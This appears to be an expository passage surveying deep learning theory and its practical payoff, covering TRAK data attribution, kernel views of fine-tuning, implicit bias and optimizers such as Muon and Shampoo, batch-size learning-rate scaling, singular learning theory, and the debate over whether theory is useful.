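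*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method that applies this idea to neural networks. It approximates a trained network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients, the approximation behind the neural tangent kernel. The gradients of a network with 10 million parameters have 10 million entries, so the method multiplies them by a random matrix to get vectors with fewer entries. In the experiments of *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), the projected gradients for CIFAR-10 had 20,480 entries. Such projections roughly preserve the inner products between gradients, and with 20,480 entries the error is around 0.7% of the product of the gradients' lengths. The method also averages its estimates over several trained models.

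Researchers test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well the attributions predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026). According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the original experiments found that TRAK was about as good as datamodels and needed much less computation.

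Later results were more mixed. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that TRAK's approximations introduce large errors, but that it can still separate examples with large influence from those with small influence. It is therefore reliable for finding the most influential examples but less so for measuring their influence. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which estimates from influence functions, an older, related method, only weakly matched the measured effects of removing or reweighting examples.

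TRAK uses the gradients of the trained network, which training has already shaped, whereas the kernel limit uses the gradients at initialization. So even if TRAK worked perfectly, it would not show that features stay fixed during training. Influence functions also rely on a linear approximation around the trained weights, without assuming infinite width. TRAK's success supports the claim that a trained network responds almost linearly to small changes in its data, which could be true even if its features changed a great deal during training.

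### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

Kernel theory has also proved fruitful in Kuhn's sense, by connecting two subjects that seemed unrelated. Engineers often fine-tune a pretrained language model, training it further on a small dataset to adapt it to a new task. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) examines why a model with 100 million parameters does not overfit when the new dataset contains only a few dozen examples. The paper extends the kernel formalism to the optimizer Adam and tests it on 14 language tasks.

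Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning often behaved like kernel regression when they presented the task as filling in a missing word. For example, one can add "It was ___" to each film review and let the model choose between "great" and "terrible", instead of adding a new output layer that labels reviews as good or bad. They also used the kernel view to explain why tuning the weights within a small subspace can be enough. If the subspace roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, it also roughly preserves the kernel, and therefore the solution.

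*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values, and uses the kernel to study which parameters are worth tuning. In both cases the kernel comes from a pretrained model, so the theory can describe how the model uses its features on a new task but cannot explain how pretraining produced them. Its success here therefore doesn't conflict with its failures on networks trained from scratch.

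### Optimizers and implicit bias

Implicit-bias theory has revealed at least one effect that accuracy figures don't show. A classifier's margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, relative to the size of the weights. Theorists proved that in simple classification problems, gradient descent keeps moving towards the solution with the largest margin even after it classifies every training example correctly. Diaz-Rodriguez describes experiments by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, who found that the margin of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also kept growing after training accuracy reached 100%.

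The same kind of analysis shows how the choice of optimizer affects the solution. Suppose again that an exact fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at (1, 2). An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, as Adam approximately does in its first steps, moves both weights equally and ends at (1.67, 1.67). Among all exact fits, this is the one whose largest weight is smallest. For the new input (1, 0), the gradient descent solution gives 1 and the sign-based solution gives 1.67.

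Theory also helps engineers adjust the learning rate when they change the batch size. A run that processes N examples in batches of B takes N/B steps, and the variance of each step's gradient is proportional to 1/B. Over the whole run, the systematic movement of the weights is proportional to Nη/B, where η is the learning rate, and the variance from noise is proportional to Nη²/B². Both stay the same if η grows in proportion to B.

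The proportional rule began as a rule of thumb, but the theory also covers cases where the rule fails. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. When noise dominates, that size is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size. Simon and colleagues report from theoretical work in 2022 that the learning rate should therefore grow only as √B. If the batch becomes 16 times as large, the learning rate should be 16 times as high for stochastic gradient descent and 4 times as high for Adam.

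Simon and colleagues also cite optimizers inspired by theory, including Shampoo (2018) and Muon (2024). Ordinary gradient descent takes large steps in directions with large gradients and hardly moves in the others. Muon evens out the steps. If the update to a weight matrix were 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, Muon would change both to 1 before applying the learning rate. Shampoo has a similar effect but also uses statistics of past gradients.

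Both optimizers have done well in demanding tests. In AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition run by the industry consortium MLCommons, a version of Shampoo won the division that allowed tuning and trained about 28% faster than the baseline. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters.

Their success offers little support for implicit-bias theory, though. Shampoo's inventors proved that it converges on convex problems, but training a deep network is not convex. Muon's developers refined it partly through contests to train a small language model as fast as possible. The theory led to a good way to change the gradient, and experiments then showed that it worked where the theorems do not apply.

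### Tools from singular learning theory and the compression account

The main product of singular learning theory is a method for estimating the local learning coefficient at many points in training. Researchers in developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms form, use it to find stages of training without first deciding which abilities to look for. The estimates tracked known changes in small transformers, but to be fruitful in Kuhn's sense, the method must reveal something new.

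In 2024 George Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. They tracked how the heads of a two-layer model took on different roles, and reported a previously unknown circuit for patterns of non-adjacent words. This is good evidence that the estimate is useful for detecting changes in small models. It doesn't confirm the theory of the posterior, because the estimate essentially measures how much the loss rises when the weights move at random, and that could reveal changes in a network even if gradient descent and the posterior behaved quite differently.

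The clearest result of the compression account is an upper limit on a network's error, such as the one Sanae Lotfi and colleagues derived for CIFAR-10. Engineers rarely need such a limit, because testing on 10,000 held-out images already gives a limit about 1.5 percentage points above the measured error, with 99% confidence. The compression limit is more useful to theorists, because it relates the error to the network's description length.

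The compression account also inspired the search for flat minima. Engineers compress networks by rounding their weights to save memory and computation, which would be worth doing even if compressibility had nothing to do with generalization.

### The dispute over the usefulness of deep learning theory

Simon and colleagues list four practical benefits of theory so far: empirical scaling laws that guide how much computation to use, the transfer of hyperparameters from small to large models, data attribution, and new optimizers. They admit that theory plays little role in everyday deep learning practice. For now they hope for "local theories" of small parts of the system, which can be useful before anyone has a theory of a whole language model.

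Critics reply that these applications are weak. They argue that the field has mostly explained known facts, with the maximal update parameterization as the notable exception. They also argue that toy models of how networks store features have been more productive than the heavier mathematics.

The list mixes different kinds of support. Researchers found scaling laws by measurement, without first deriving them from a theory. TRAK needs only part of kernel theory, and the theorems behind Shampoo concern convex problems. Hyperparameter transfer is the best example because the theory fixed the scaling exponents in advance. It has also raised the new question of why the best settings stop changing at such modest widths. According to Simon and colleagues, recent work suggests that a few network statistics stabilize quickly as width grows and approximately determine the best settings.

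The charge that theory only explains known facts is too strong, because the depth limit under dropout, ungrokking and the pixel-by-pixel predictions of generated images were all new results. But most of them came from small networks, so they do not resolve the complaint about usefulness.

Other researchers conclude from the weak connection to large language models that theorists have studied the wrong thing and need a theory of data. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment that offers some support for this view. Image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise, which suggests that the training data largely determined the result.

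A theory of data alone could not explain generalization. A program that gives the same answer to every input will not generalize, however much structure the data contain. In the grokking experiments, small transformers trained on identical data generalized with some weight decay settings but not others. Simon and colleagues argue that researchers need theories of both the structure in data and how a model learns it. Cagnetta and colleagues use both when they derive scaling exponents from statistics of text and an assumption about how quickly the model learns.

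### Theories that engineers do not use

A lack of engineering use does not show that a theory is probably bad, although some critics argue that it does. General relativity had almost no practical use for decades after Einstein published it in 1915, though it was as accurate then as it is now. Today, engineers who run satellite navigation use it to correct the satellites' clocks, which would otherwise drift by about 38 microseconds a day and cause errors of roughly 10 kilometres.

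Engineers may ignore a theory for several reasons, and only some of them count against it. The theory may be wrong about the networks they build, as the kernel limit is about the exponents of learning curves. It may be accurate but impractical, like a central flow, which takes more computation than training the network. Or a quick experiment may answer the same question.

Nguyen notes that successful results in AI usually come from exploratory experiments and seldom from confirming a prediction. Engineers who work this way may never look for a theory that could help them.

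Lack of use is some evidence against a theory that is meant to provide something engineers badly want. Training a large model is expensive, so engineers would quickly adopt a formula that reliably predicted its test loss from the data and architecture. Since nobody uses one, there is good reason to believe that no such formula exists yet. But this doesn't justify rejecting a theory with a different aim, such as explaining why random labels are harder to compress than real ones.

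Simon and colleagues can't dismiss the complaint so easily, because they made usefulness one of their standards. Their goals include greatly reducing hyperparameter tuning, building tools that predict how to design a dataset, and laying rigorous foundations for work on AI safety. Only the first goal has led to a method that works on large language models.
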